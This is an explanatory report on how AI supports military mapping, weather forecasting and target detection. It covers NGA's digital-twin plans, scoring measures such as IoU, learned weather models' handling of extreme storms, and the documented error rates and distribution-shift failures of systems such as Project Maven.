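According to NGA, Whitworth told a Pentagon conference in October 2024 that precision on a map is "all about the z", meaning elevation. If a map puts a target 10 meters too high, a weapon descending at 45 degrees will pass through the recorded point 10 meters above the ground and land about 10 meters beyond the target.

Mapmakers measure height by comparing images taken from two angles, timing laser pulses from an aircraft, or combining the signals of two radar satellites. NGA has elevation data for the whole earth at 12-meter resolution, which can be too coarse to show a ditch or a low wall. Whitworth expected a 2-meter mesh of the world by the end of 2025, but the agency's overview from that year still lists worldwide coverage at 12 meters.

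Helicopter pilots need a height model that includes roofs and treetops, while tank crews need one that shows only bare earth. Software makes the bare-earth model by removing whatever stands on the ground, and anything it misses looks like a hill.

Models can estimate building heights from ordinary satellite data in places that have no airborne laser survey. *GeoFormer* (2026) reports a typical error of 3.6 meters, about one story, in Suwon, a South Korean city absent from the training data. That figure covers a subset with average heights of 5 to 15 meters, so it does not measure accuracy for tower blocks. Only 30% of the building outlines available for Suwon had a recorded height to check against.

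### Finding what has changed

Change detection lets map editors redraw only the places that have changed. *FOTBCD* (Moubane, 2026) tested a model that processes an earlier and a later image in the same way, compares the results and marks the pixels where a building has appeared or disappeared.

The two images have to line up. If one is 5 meters out of place, an unchanged building 20 meters square will seem to have lost a 100-square-meter strip on one side and gained one on the other. Differences in shadows, season and camera angle also cause false alerts.

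The check can only find changes that happened before the later image was taken. France's mapping agency, whose data Moubane used, photographs each region from the air every three to four years. Satellites pass over much more often, but their images are usually less sharp.

### The Foundation Digital Twin

NGA plans to replace separate collections of map data with a Foundation Digital Twin, a three-dimensional digital model of the world that it would keep updating. Change detection will be a key part of the program, and the agency expects to take ten years to reach full capability, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Plans Program For Digital Twin Of The World*.

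On 5 March 2026, NGA asked companies what they could offer for automated feature extraction. Its notice, *Foundation Digital Twin Auto Feature Extraction (FDT AFE)* (2026), calls the need "mission-critical" but makes no commitment to buy. The agency was most interested in features it considers "valuable but challenging", according to Intelligence Community News' *NGA posts FDT AFE RFI*.

Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* describes software that would find objects in optical, radar and other imagery, outline them and assign attributes. It would also attach confidence scores to guide the analysts who correct the results. NGA's examples include power lines, pipelines, runways and whole cities, with buildings sorted by type and grouped into larger sites such as military installations.

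NGA wants at least 90% accuracy, and 99% for certain types of feature. Accuracy can mean the share of outlines that match a real building, the share of real buildings found, or the share of buildings labelled with the right type. A system could reach 99% on one of these measures and fall well short on another. An error rate of 1% across NGA's five billion features would mean 50 million errors.

### Nautical charts

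NGA supplies about 13,000 electronic sea charts, and foreign partners make roughly three-quarters of them. Many older charts exist only as pictures. To use one in a navigation system, analysts have had to copy tens of thousands of depths, obstructions and other details by hand.

The defense contractor Leidos sells a tool called RAVe that converts images of charts into data with coordinates. In *How AI Is Transforming Geospatial Intelligence*, the company says the tool is correct on the first attempt in more than 99.99% of cases and does in minutes work that once took up to 40 hours. Leidos doesn't define a case, identify the charts it tested or say whether a missing rock counts the same as a misspelled name. That error rate would mean about three errors in a chart with 30,000 entries if a case is one entry, or about one faulty chart in NGA's entire collection if a case is a whole chart.

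Leidos also reports that hands-on labor fell by only about half. If conversion now takes minutes, most of the remaining work is probably checking, which suggests that analysts don't rely on the 99.99% figure.

RAVe copies existing charts and doesn't survey the sea, so if the original puts a reef in the wrong place, even a perfect conversion will repeat the error. Leidos says it is extending the tool to compare its output with satellite and aerial images, which could catch some of these errors for features near the surface.

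### What the usual score measures

Researchers usually score a drawn outline the same way as the launcher's box, by dividing the area where it overlaps the correct outline by the total area the two cover together. They call this score intersection over union (IoU). A perfect match scores 1, outlines that don't overlap score 0, and 0.5 or more usually counts as correct.

If the software draws the same 20-meter-square building 5 meters too far east, the outline still passes. The real and drawn outlines each cover 400 square meters and overlap by 15 × 20 = 300 square meters. Together they cover 400 + 400 − 300 = 500 square meters, so the IoU is 300 ÷ 500 = 0.6.

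A larger building can be mapped further from its true position and still pass. If the outline of a building of width *w* is shifted sideways by a distance *d*, its IoU is (*w* − *d*) ÷ (*w* + *d*), which stays at 0.5 or above until the shift exceeds a third of the width. A hut 6 meters wide fails if its outline is more than 2 meters out of place, while a warehouse 60 meters wide can be out by up to 20 meters.

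In *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, a study for the World Bank, Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026) therefore added a second test, which measures how much of each matched outline lies within 2 meters of the true one. In the example, just under half does, so the shift shows up clearly.

As with the mislabeled fuel trucks, neither test helps if the reference has the same fault. If people trace the reference outlines on an image that is 5 meters out of place, the software can score close to 1 even though every building is in the wrong place.

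### Five kinds of map error

Position is one of five ways in which a map can be wrong.

| Error | Example | What an IoU test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A building is 5 meters too far east | Only shifts that are large for the building's size |
| Omission | A house under trees is missing | Lower recall, if the reference includes the house |
| Invention | A row of shipping containers appears as a building | Lower precision |
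| Attribute | The map records a clinic as a warehouse | Nothing |
| Age | A demolished house is still on the map | Nothing, unless the reference is newer |

A map that misses some buildings and shows others that don't exist can still get the total building area about right, because the errors offset each other. Balogun and colleagues compared global building maps with reference outlines in 135 areas. On one map, 3D-GloBFP, the total building area was typically within 5% of the reference, but only 45% of the real buildings were correctly outlined, and 54% of the buildings shown had no match in the reference. Such a map might be adequate for an aid agency estimating a district's population, but not for a pilot looking for a particular house.

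Overture, the best of the outline maps, typically showed 93% of buildings, and 72% of its outlines were correct. The true figures may be lower, because Overture and some of the reference data both draw on OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit. The false outlines on all three maps were typically small, at 58 to 72 square meters.

A good map can score badly if the reference it is checked against is from a different date. When Balogun and colleagues compared one settlement map with references from about the same date, its score rose by an average of 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1, and by 0.35 in one area. Some of the buildings that had been counted as errors were real but newer than the reference. An old map can also score well if the reference is equally old.

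### Places the model was not trained on

Armed forces often need maps of countries for which they have few labeled images. Moubane trained the same change-detection model separately on three places and tested each version on all three. The table gives the intersection over union (IoU) for the changed areas.

| Trained on | Tested in France | Tested in Texas | Tested in Christchurch |
|---|---|---|---|
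| France | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Texas | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The French test areas were in three departments that Moubane had kept out of training, so the model worked well in new places within its own country. The versions trained in Texas and Christchurch lost more than half their score in France. Moubane concludes that training on varied places helps, but the French version, trained on 25 departments, did no better in Texas than the Texan version did in France. Geography doesn't explain the whole drop, because the images also differed in sharpness, and the Texan labels focus on new construction while the French ones include demolition. The Christchurch version's score of 0.73 in Texas is odd compared with the French version's 0.30, and the test needs repeating.

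*ShadowTransfer* (Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri, 2026) removed most of those differences by using images from one US aerial program. The study trained models to find shadows in two of three cities (Chicago, Miami and Phoenix) and tested them in the third. Their average IoU was 3.5 to 7.8 points out of 100 lower than that of models trained in the test city. Using four times as many training images closed the gap by less than one point, and six of eight techniques meant to help models adapt widened it on average.

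In the new city, the models gave low scores to real shadows but still labelled the background with high confidence. Mittal and colleagues found the same pattern with buildings in Austin, Chicago and Vienna. Mapping software that keeps only high-scoring pixels would therefore leave out real buildings more often than it would add false ones. As with missed launchers, an editor who reviews only the software's output won't see these omissions.

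The accuracy of finished world maps of buildings also varies by region. Lahrichi and colleagues compared four of them with 1.49 million buildings outlined by hand. They scored each map using R², which is 1 when a map matches the building area in every grid cell and 0 when it does no better than the overall average. Three maps scored 0.81 to 0.92 in the Americas and Oceania but 0.57 to 0.77 in Africa and Asia. The fourth, the European Commission's GHSL, scored −0.37 in Africa, where it showed more than twice the true building area. Half the reference images date from 2017 or earlier, so in fast-growing cities some of these apparent errors may be buildings that went up after the images were taken.

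Other sensors don't remove the problem. *PCFootprint* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that aerial laser data in Estonia varied between regions from 0.9 to 20.9 points per square meter, mainly because flight height and sensors differed. Small buildings are harder to detect where the points are sparse. In one hard test of land mapping with radar, the best model in *CrossEarth-SAR* (2026) reached an average IoU of only 25% when both the region and the polarization (the direction in which the radar waves vibrate) were new.

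Peng and colleagues trained their road-mapping tool on images from 223 cities in 38 countries and tested it in Boston, Birmingham and Shanghai. After five rounds of simulated corrections, the roads it drew scored 0.84 for overlap with the real ones, but only 0.62 on a measure that compares the shortest routes through the two networks. Most road datasets cover towns, which is a drawback for armies that travel on off-road tracks. *Beyond Endpoints* (2025) introduced the first dataset of off-road routes to span continents.

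One remedy is to create artificial training images of the target region. *Synthetic Data Matters* (2025) generated them from OpenStreetMap roads and buildings, and scores for buildings rose by up to 12%, or 29% in certain cases. The method needs a reasonable starting map, but OpenStreetMap's building coverage is relatively sparse in Africa and South America.

### Right outline, wrong use

A map can outline a building perfectly and still be wrong about its use, since no sensor records that. In its request, NGA asks for attributes based on "observable characteristics", so software would have to estimate a building's use from its size, layout and surroundings. Such estimates work for a typical factory or apartment block but fail for a barracks that has become a school.

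Software that groups buildings into larger sites can mislabel civilian buildings. If it treats everything near a military compound as part of the compound, it can label a clinic just outside the fence as military. A model that looks for new and demolished buildings won't correct the label, because the clinic hasn't changed.

An update can make the error harder to notice. Suppose software redraws the outline of the old barracks from last week's image and keeps the rest of the record. If the record has a single date, that date is now last week, although the word "barracks" may come from a ten-year-old map. If the record gave a separate date and source for the building's outline and its use, an officer could see how old each piece of information is.

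Someone also has to find out what the building is currently used for. NGA's human geographers study where people live, learn, worship and get medical care. They maintain about two million features, compared with more than five billion in the topographic database. An out-of-date record was also involved in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

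## How does AI track weather, sea and terrain for military use?

Even with an accurate map, the commander's trucks won't reach the launcher base if rain has turned the ground beside the road to mud. Aircrews need to know about cloud, wind, icing and turbulence. Ships' crews need wave heights, currents and ice, and submarine crews need the water temperature at different depths for their sonar. People using drone cameras need to know whether cloud, dust or smoke will hide the ground. Planners also ask for maps of floods and fires, which can close roads.

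In the United States, Air Force Weather supplies these products to the Air Force, Space Force, Army and intelligence agencies. It receives around 30 million requests a month from users on classified networks, according to Albon (2025) in *For Air Force weather experts, the cloud is the future*. Much of its raw data is unclassified and comes from commercial firms and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the civilian agency that runs the US weather service.

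### How a learned weather model works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture between them. Learned models are trained on past weather data instead. An Air Force researcher told Air University that "nobody is putting explicit physical equations into them".

The training examples come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecasting center, made the most widely used one, ERA5, by fitting a physics-based model to decades of observations. Learned models therefore still depend on physics for their training data. The learned model is given the state of the atmosphere at one moment and trained to predict the state six hours later. ERA5 supplies the correct answers, and the rest of the training works as it does for a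 launcher detector.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model. It uses a grid of roughly a million points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 kilometers at the equator. Each point has 84 values, covering six quantities at 13 levels of the atmosphere and six more at the surface. The model takes the two latest weather states, about 87 million numbers each, and computes the next. It repeats this step 60 times to make a 15-day forecast, using its own output as input, so an error in an early step can grow in later ones.

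Forecasters estimate the chance of an outcome by running a model many times with small variations, a set of runs called an ensemble. If 15 out of 50 runs predict a gale at a port, the chance of a gale is 30%, provided the ensemble is well calibrated. Because learned models run quickly, WeatherNext Cyclones can produce 1,000 runs, which helps with rare outcomes that 50 runs might miss.

### Accuracy, speed and cost

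Learned models now generally forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based ones. Alet and colleagues compared their learned model with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones from 2023 and 2024. In five-day forecasts, the learned model misplaced the storm by an average of 230 kilometers, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. The ensemble's error was already 230 kilometers at 3.75 days, so the learned model gave about 30 hours' more warning at the same accuracy.

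AI forecasts were long weak on wind speed, because a 28-kilometer grid smooths out the violent core of a storm. The DeepMind team added records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data, and the model then beat NOAA's specialized high-resolution hurricane model on wind speed too. Staff of the US National Hurricane Center and the UK Met Office helped write the paper.

NOAA put its AI weather model, AIGFS, into operation in December 2025. It adapted the model from Google DeepMind's GraphCast, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. TechSpot reports that a 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing its physics-based equivalent needs, though that excludes training. NOAA also built an AI ensemble, whose forecasts stay useful 18 to 24 hours further ahead than those of the older physics-based ensemble. In early tests, an ensemble that combined both kinds of model beat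 either kind alone (ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*). A NOAA spokesperson told CBS News that the agency doesn't intend the new models to replace the old ones.

Learned weather models need little computing power, which matters to armed forces because a ship or a forward base could run its own forecasts. A researcher at Air University said a home computer can produce a ten-day global forecast in about 20 minutes with a learned model, while the leading physics-based models need an hour on one of the most powerful supercomputers. But the computer still needs an up-to-date description of the atmosphere to start from.

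### Which armed forces use it

The US Air Force's Global Synthetic Weather Radar is the clearest case of operational use. It estimates what a weather radar would show in places that have none. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it and trained it against NASA precipitation data. It uses satellite images, lightning reports and the output of the Air Force's weather model. According to the 557th Weather Wing's *Global Synthetic Weather Radar*, it forecasts up to 12 hours ahead, and airmen check its output against satellite images and other data. Its estimates are hardest to check in places without radar, which are the places it is meant to cover. A talk at the American Meteorological Society (2024) described the difficulty of training a version that works worldwide.

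In November 2024, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Greene, the Air Force's head of AI strategy for weather, listed only a few successes, including the radar. In *USAF Weather Perspective*, Greene (2024) wrote that adoption was "still in its infancy" and named trust, biased data and a lack of guidance among the obstacles. In one local effort, a senior airman showed commanders an AI tool he had built to analyze weather data in March 2026, according to a caption in the US Air Force's *Planes over water* (2026). The caption includes no statement that forecasters rely on the tool.

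The US Navy's operational model for local forecasts, COAMPS, is based on physics. The Naval Research Laboratory, which develops COAMPS, also works on machine-learning prediction. *High-Resolution Environmental Forecasting*, an unofficial guide from rallypointone, describes a Navy request for proposals for AI software that would forecast winds and storm surges at the scale of a single stretch of coast. Such requests come early in development, well before operational use.

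Ocean forecasting with machine learning is less mature. NOAA's *AMS AI Presentations* lists slow currents and the links between layers of water among the difficulties, and the agency is still developing a combined model of the atmosphere and ocean. China's National University of Defense Technology has published XiHe, a machine-learning ocean model, but publication doesn't show that the Chinese navy uses it.

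Britain's Met Office, which forecasts for the armed forces as well as the public, is developing a machine-learning model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute (Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction*). NATO gets its forecasts from its members' weather services. Most European members belong to ECMWF or cooperate with it, and ECMWF has run a machine-learning model operationally since 2025. Machine-learning forecasts can therefore reach NATO planners without any military AI program, as NOAA's can reach the US Air Force.

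### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Militaries care about rare weather because a single typhoon can damage a fleet or close an island airfield. An AI weather model has few examples of the worst storms to learn from, and none of a storm stronger than any on record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how models handle such storms. The US Navy's research office helped fund the work.

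The researchers trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its center, which is lower in stronger storms. To remove the strong cyclones (roughly Categories 3 to 5), they deleted every sample in which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which was a quarter of the data. For a control version, they deleted a quarter of the samples at random but kept all the strong cyclones, to check whether any loss of accuracy came simply from having less data. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, for 25 models in total, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

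| What the team left out of training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random samples without strong cyclones | About as good as with nothing left out |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Much better than with none anywhere; as good as full training for 3 of 13 storms there |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Much better than with none anywhere |

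The failure was large for Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the fully trained and control models took its pressure below 970 hectopascals, the team's threshold for Category 5. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones showed the storm weakening at first, and its pressure then stayed above 980, a moderate Category 3. When the team started these models from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken.

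These models still predicted the storms' tracks about as well as the others and scored just as well on everyday global weather. A forecasting center that checked only its usual scores would have missed the problem. A fleet commander using the forecasts would have expected a storm at the right place and time, but with winds that the ships could ride out.

The test was harsh because it left a gap between Category 2 and Category 5. Real training data include Category 5 storms, and the next record storm may be only slightly stronger. FourCastNet is also an older model, which the team chose because training it 25 times took little compute. They expected newer models to share the weakness because they learn in the same way, but didn't test any.

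### Later evidence on extremes

The same group later studied a real storm, which dropped 60 millimeters of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours in April 2024, almost twice the 33-millimeter maximum for that area in the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two learned models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimeters five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less rain than the training maximum.

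Similar storms with at least as much rain had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the team concluded that the models had learned from those. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. This agrees with the cyclone experiment, in which strong storms in one ocean helped a model forecast them in another. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai rain quite accurately.

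Studies published in 2026 disagree about whether learned models are worse than physics-based ones at forecasting extremes. In April, Zhang and colleagues reported that physics-based models did better on record-breaking weather. In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that learned models did better on record heat over land, in every region and at every lead time they examined. They attribute many of the earlier results to comparing single forecasts instead of ensembles. For example, if temperatures of 40 and 50 degrees are equally likely, a model trained to minimize squared error will do best by forecasting 45 and so miss the extreme, while an ensemble can put half its runs at 50.

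Two other papers support them. *Beyond the record* (2026) found that learned ensembles beat leading physics-based systems on most variables, even when conditions exceeded local records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same method to convert single forecasts from both kinds of model into probabilities, and the learned models' forecasts were still more informative in most settings.

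Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI ensemble forecasts of cyclones with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The best AI model, Google's FGN, forecast position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. It still underestimated peak winds, and its ensemble had calibration errors, so a commander couldn't take its stated chance of hurricane-force wind at face value. AI forecasts may also be less accurate for rare movements. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that an older Chinese model, Pangu-Weather, predicted typhoon tracks well overall but did poorly on sudden turns, such as Khanun's in 2023.

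None of the later tests removed strong storms from the training data, so they don't overturn the 2025 result. An event that breaks a local record usually has a match elsewhere in the world, and learned models now handle such events well. For a storm stronger than any in the global record, the cyclone experiment is still a reason to run a physics-based model alongside the learned one. Another remedy is to create the missing examples. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower. Planners could rehearse with such storms, and developers could train models on them.

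### Ice, ground and damage

Ice charts start from two kinds of satellite data, microwave readings and radar images. Microwave sensors measure the surface's natural emission through cloud and darkness, and software uses this to estimate how much of each grid cell, often 25 kilometers wide, is ice. The estimates are typically within about 5 percentage points in winter and about 15 in summer, when meltwater on top of the ice looks like open sea. A summer cell charted as 80% ice may therefore hold between 65% and 95%. Radar images show far more detail, and developers train models on them to outline the ice automatically. However, wind-roughened water can look like ice on radar, and the training labels come from charts that analysts drew by eye, which may contain mistakes.

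Armies predict how fast a vehicle can cross a piece of ground, and their standard tool is the NATO Reference Mobility Model, which dates from the 1970s. It combines slope, vegetation, soil strength and the vehicle's weight and tires or tracks. Machine learning is used mainly to estimate soil and plant cover from imagery, and to approximate slow simulations. Errors in the inputs are easier to measure than errors in the finished map, because checking the map requires driving vehicles over the ground. NASA's SMAP satellite, for example, measures soil moisture with a typical error of about 0.04 cubic meters of water per cubic meter of soil, which is about a ninth of the range for a soil that holds 0.10 when dry and 0.45 when soaked. Each SMAP reading also averages an area tens of kilometers wide, so it cannot show a hollow 10 meters across where a truck could get stuck.

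Software can grade each building's damage after an earthquake, storm or bombardment by comparing images taken before and after. In 2019 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit held a contest, xView2, with more than 850,000 labeled buildings and four grades from undamaged to destroyed. The winning entry scored about 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. If both were 0.8 for destroyed buildings, a map of a city with 1,000 destroyed buildings would miss 200 and wrongly mark 200 others. The middle grades are harder, because a building can lose its ground floor while its roof stays intact.

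Fire maps come from satellites that detect heat. VIIRS, a common sensor, detects fires in pixels 375 meters wide, so a detection may not show which side of a road is burning. Heat alone also doesn't show whether a fire was caused by shelling or by a farmer burning stubble.

### When a sensor disappears

All these products depend on instruments that their operators can switch off. Since 1987, microwave sensors on US military weather satellites have supplied much of the world's record of sea ice. In June 2025, the Defense Department gave users days' notice that it would stop sharing the data at the end of the month. It postponed the cut-off by a month, then agreed to continue until the sensors failed or the program reached its planned end in September 2026. The National Snow and Ice Data Center in Colorado, which publishes a widely used daily ice record, moved to AMSR2, a Japanese sensor. Japan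 launched the satellite carrying AMSR2 in 2012, with a design life of five years, and launched a successor in 2025.

A replacement sensor gives slightly different readings of the same ice, so a model trained only on the old sensor's readings may make new errors (a form of distribution shift). Developers need a period when both sensors are working so they can adjust their software.

Learned weather models depend on sensors as much as physics-based ones do. WeatherNext Cyclones starts from ECMWF's analysis of the atmosphere, which combines readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ships. Machine learning can't yet fully replace the systems that produce such an analysis, according to the NOAA presentations. A ship that loses its communications can run the model on board, but only from an old analysis. Between 3.75 and five days ahead, the position error of ECMWF's own ensemble grew by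 about 110 kilometers a day, so using an analysis one day out of date would add roughly that much error.

War removes observations from the areas where forces need them. Airliners stop flying over and reporting temperatures, and weather stations close. Weather balloons use satellite navigation to measure the wind, so jamming can spoil their reports. Military radars and other transmitters near the SMAP satellite's frequency can drown out the faint natural signal it measures from the soil. Software can fill these gaps with estimates, and the resulting map may look as complete as one based on measurements.

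### How a forecast error enters a plan

Staffs turn this information into an overlay, a transparent layer on the digital map that colors ground green where vehicles can move and red where they can't. Suppose the trucks bound for the launcher base have to leave the road and cross a clay field that can support them until 35 millimeters of rain has fallen. The forecast is 31 millimeters, so the software colors the field green. AIFS underestimated the total rainfall of the Dubai storm by about 15%. If this forecast is too low by the same proportion, 36.5 millimeters will fall and the trucks will sink. Because the overlay has only two colors, a small error in the rain forecast is enough to turn a field green when it should be red.

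The forecast may have contained a warning that the overlay left out. If 15 of the 50 runs in the ensemble gave more than 35 millimeters, the chance of getting stuck was 30%. If a detour takes two hours and freeing the trucks takes ten, the expected delay from crossing the field is three hours, so the detour is the better choice. An officer who sees only green has no reason to make that calculation. The research group that designed a successor to NATO's mobility model recognized the problem and worked on maps that show the probability of getting across.

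Route-planning software makes the loss harder to notice because it treats green as certain and shows a single route on the map. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a South Korean system that would draft whole plans by analyzing terrain and weather, predicting what the enemy is likely to do, and working out maneuvers in response. They warn that mistakes in the terrain and weather analysis make the predictions about the enemy less accurate, and that maneuver plans based on those predictions may fail. For example, if the overlay shows a marsh as impassable when a hard frost has made it firm enough for tanks, the software may rule out an attack from that side and the commander may leave that side unguarded.

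## How often are these systems wrong, and why?

Armed forces publish almost nothing about how often their AI is wrong. The best-known figures for Project Maven date from 2024, when its software identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers. Officials have since said the models improved but have given no numbers. Researchers know more about the causes of errors, which include unfamiliar places, bad weather, decoys and mislabeled training images. Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when it searches for something rare.

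### Why most alerts can be false

Precision and recall, the two measures of a detector's results, have simple formulas:

Precision = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alerts)

Recall = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + missed targets)

Suppose the images of a region show 10,000 vehicle-like objects, and 50 of them are missile launchers. Suppose also that a detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects. It finds 45 launchers, misses 5 and raises about 100 false alerts. Its precision is 45 ÷ 145, or 31%, so about two alerts in three are wrong.

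A supplier could truthfully call this detector 99% accurate, because it sorts 9,895 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A program that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.5%, because it would misclassify only the 50 launchers.

Precision also depends on where the detector is used. If analysts use other intelligence to choose an area where 500 of 10,000 objects are launchers, the same detector finds 450 of them and raises 95 false alerts, so its precision rises to 83%. A precision figure from a test therefore applies only where the target is about as common as it was in the test.

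A second sensor can help a lot. The table assumes that it performs as well as the first and that staff count an object as a launcher only if both flag it.

| Sensors | Launchers found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Two, with independent errors | 41 | 1 | 98% |
| Two that share half their false alerts | 41 | 50 | 45% |
| Two that share all their false alerts | 41 | 100 | 29% |

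If the two sensors make independent errors, adding the second removes almost every false alert but causes four more launchers to be missed. If both sensors mistake the same fuel trucks for launchers, the second removes no false alerts and four more launchers are still missed, so the result is slightly worse than with one sensor.

Different systems often make the same errors because they falsely flag whatever most resembles the target. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, describe SKYNET, a US program that searched phone data from Pakistan for terrorism suspects. It marked a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he often traveled to areas where militants were active. A second program that also looked at travel would probably have marked him too.

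### The public figures for Maven

Reports of Project Maven's early accuracy differ. In December 2017, the Maven team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East to find objects in drone video. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that it was about 80% accurate a week later. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that more than half the detections were wrong in Somalia, where Maven's first algorithms also arrived that year. The two figures come from different places and may measure different things.

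The Somalia algorithms labeled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the same book in The Economist. The boxes they drew around objects also flickered. Manson explains in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each video frame separately, so a box could appear in one frame and vanish in the next. At 30 frames a second, a model that detects a truck in 90% of frames misses it in three frames every second. Analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software.

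Critics most often quote the Pentagon's own figures, which Bloomberg published in 2024. Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60%, and 30% or less in snow. Toh and Ayoub write that the 60% applied in near-perfect conditions, but The Kyiv Independent describes a test on various types of imagery.

Neither account defines "correctly". The 60% could be recall, meaning Maven missed 40 of every 100 tanks, or precision, meaning 40 of every 100 objects it labelled as tanks were something else. The accounts also omit the numbers of images and false alarms, so readers can't work out from the figures how many alerts a unit in the field should believe.

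According to Manson's book, Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometer long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, a 10-by-10-kilometer image of the launcher base would contain 1,000 of them. The review doesn't give the confidence threshold or the types of object for this figure.

No official accuracy figure has been made public since those from 2024, which are now out of date. NGA says Maven's achievements include models that "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, without naming a test. CSIS writes that the performance of MSS has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no error rate. The improvement is plausible, since computer vision has advanced everywhere.

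### New places and new angles

Some of the largest recorded drops in performance came from distribution shift, where a model is used in conditions that differ from its training data. According to The Economist's review, Maven models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines. People were harder to pick out against thick green jungle than against Afghanistan's dusty yellow ground.

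A change of camera angle can also make these systems less accurate. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to find a single missile viewed at an angle, then tested whether it could find several missiles viewed from almost directly overhead, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. In that 2021 test, the program was correct about 25% of the time.

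*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of research on object detectors, distinguishes several causes of such failures. In a covariate shift, the images look different because of a new sensor, resolution or light, but the objects themselves are the same. A label shift changes how common each type of object is. If one object in 20,000 were a launcher instead of one in 200, the detector in the worked example would raise about 220 false alerts for each launcher it found. A contextual shift changes the surroundings. A model trained only on images of launchers on concrete pads may rely on the concrete and miss a launcher under trees. These shifts often occur together, as they did between Afghanistan and the Philippines.

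More varied training data helps, but more in some places than in others. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that vehicle detectors trained in one region did worse in others, where the roads, vehicles, light and camera angles differed. They used an image generator to make training pictures that resembled the new region. Compared with training on the original region alone, this raised a score that combines precision and recall by 4% to 23%, depending on the regions.

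Real images of the new place are better, if a force can get them. Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. American staff collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv. Forces rarely get so many examples in one place. Even after retraining, the algorithms had trouble with tanks that had lost their turrets.

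Operators don't always notice when a model becomes less accurate. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston. It may do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different, but it would still produce a tidy map. Software can compare incoming images with the training data and warn operators when they differ. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested three such tools for drones, measuring both accuracy and speed. Speed matters because a drone may finish its search before a slow tool gives its warning.

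### Weather and blur

Snow halved Maven's score for tanks, and laboratory tests show similar losses. In 2019 Claudio Michaelis and colleagues at the University of Tübingen added artificial snow, fog, blur and other distortions to ordinary photographs. The performance of standard detectors fell to 30–60% of its original level. Manson told Hendrix that spray on a drone boat's lens could stop an algorithm from tracking a ship.

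Low resolution sets a harder limit. In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army scientist, measured how much detail people need to make out a military vehicle. He counted the pairs of dark and light lines that an observer could distinguish across the vehicle's narrow side. To succeed half the time, people needed about one pair to detect that something was there, four to recognize its type and 6.4 to identify the model.

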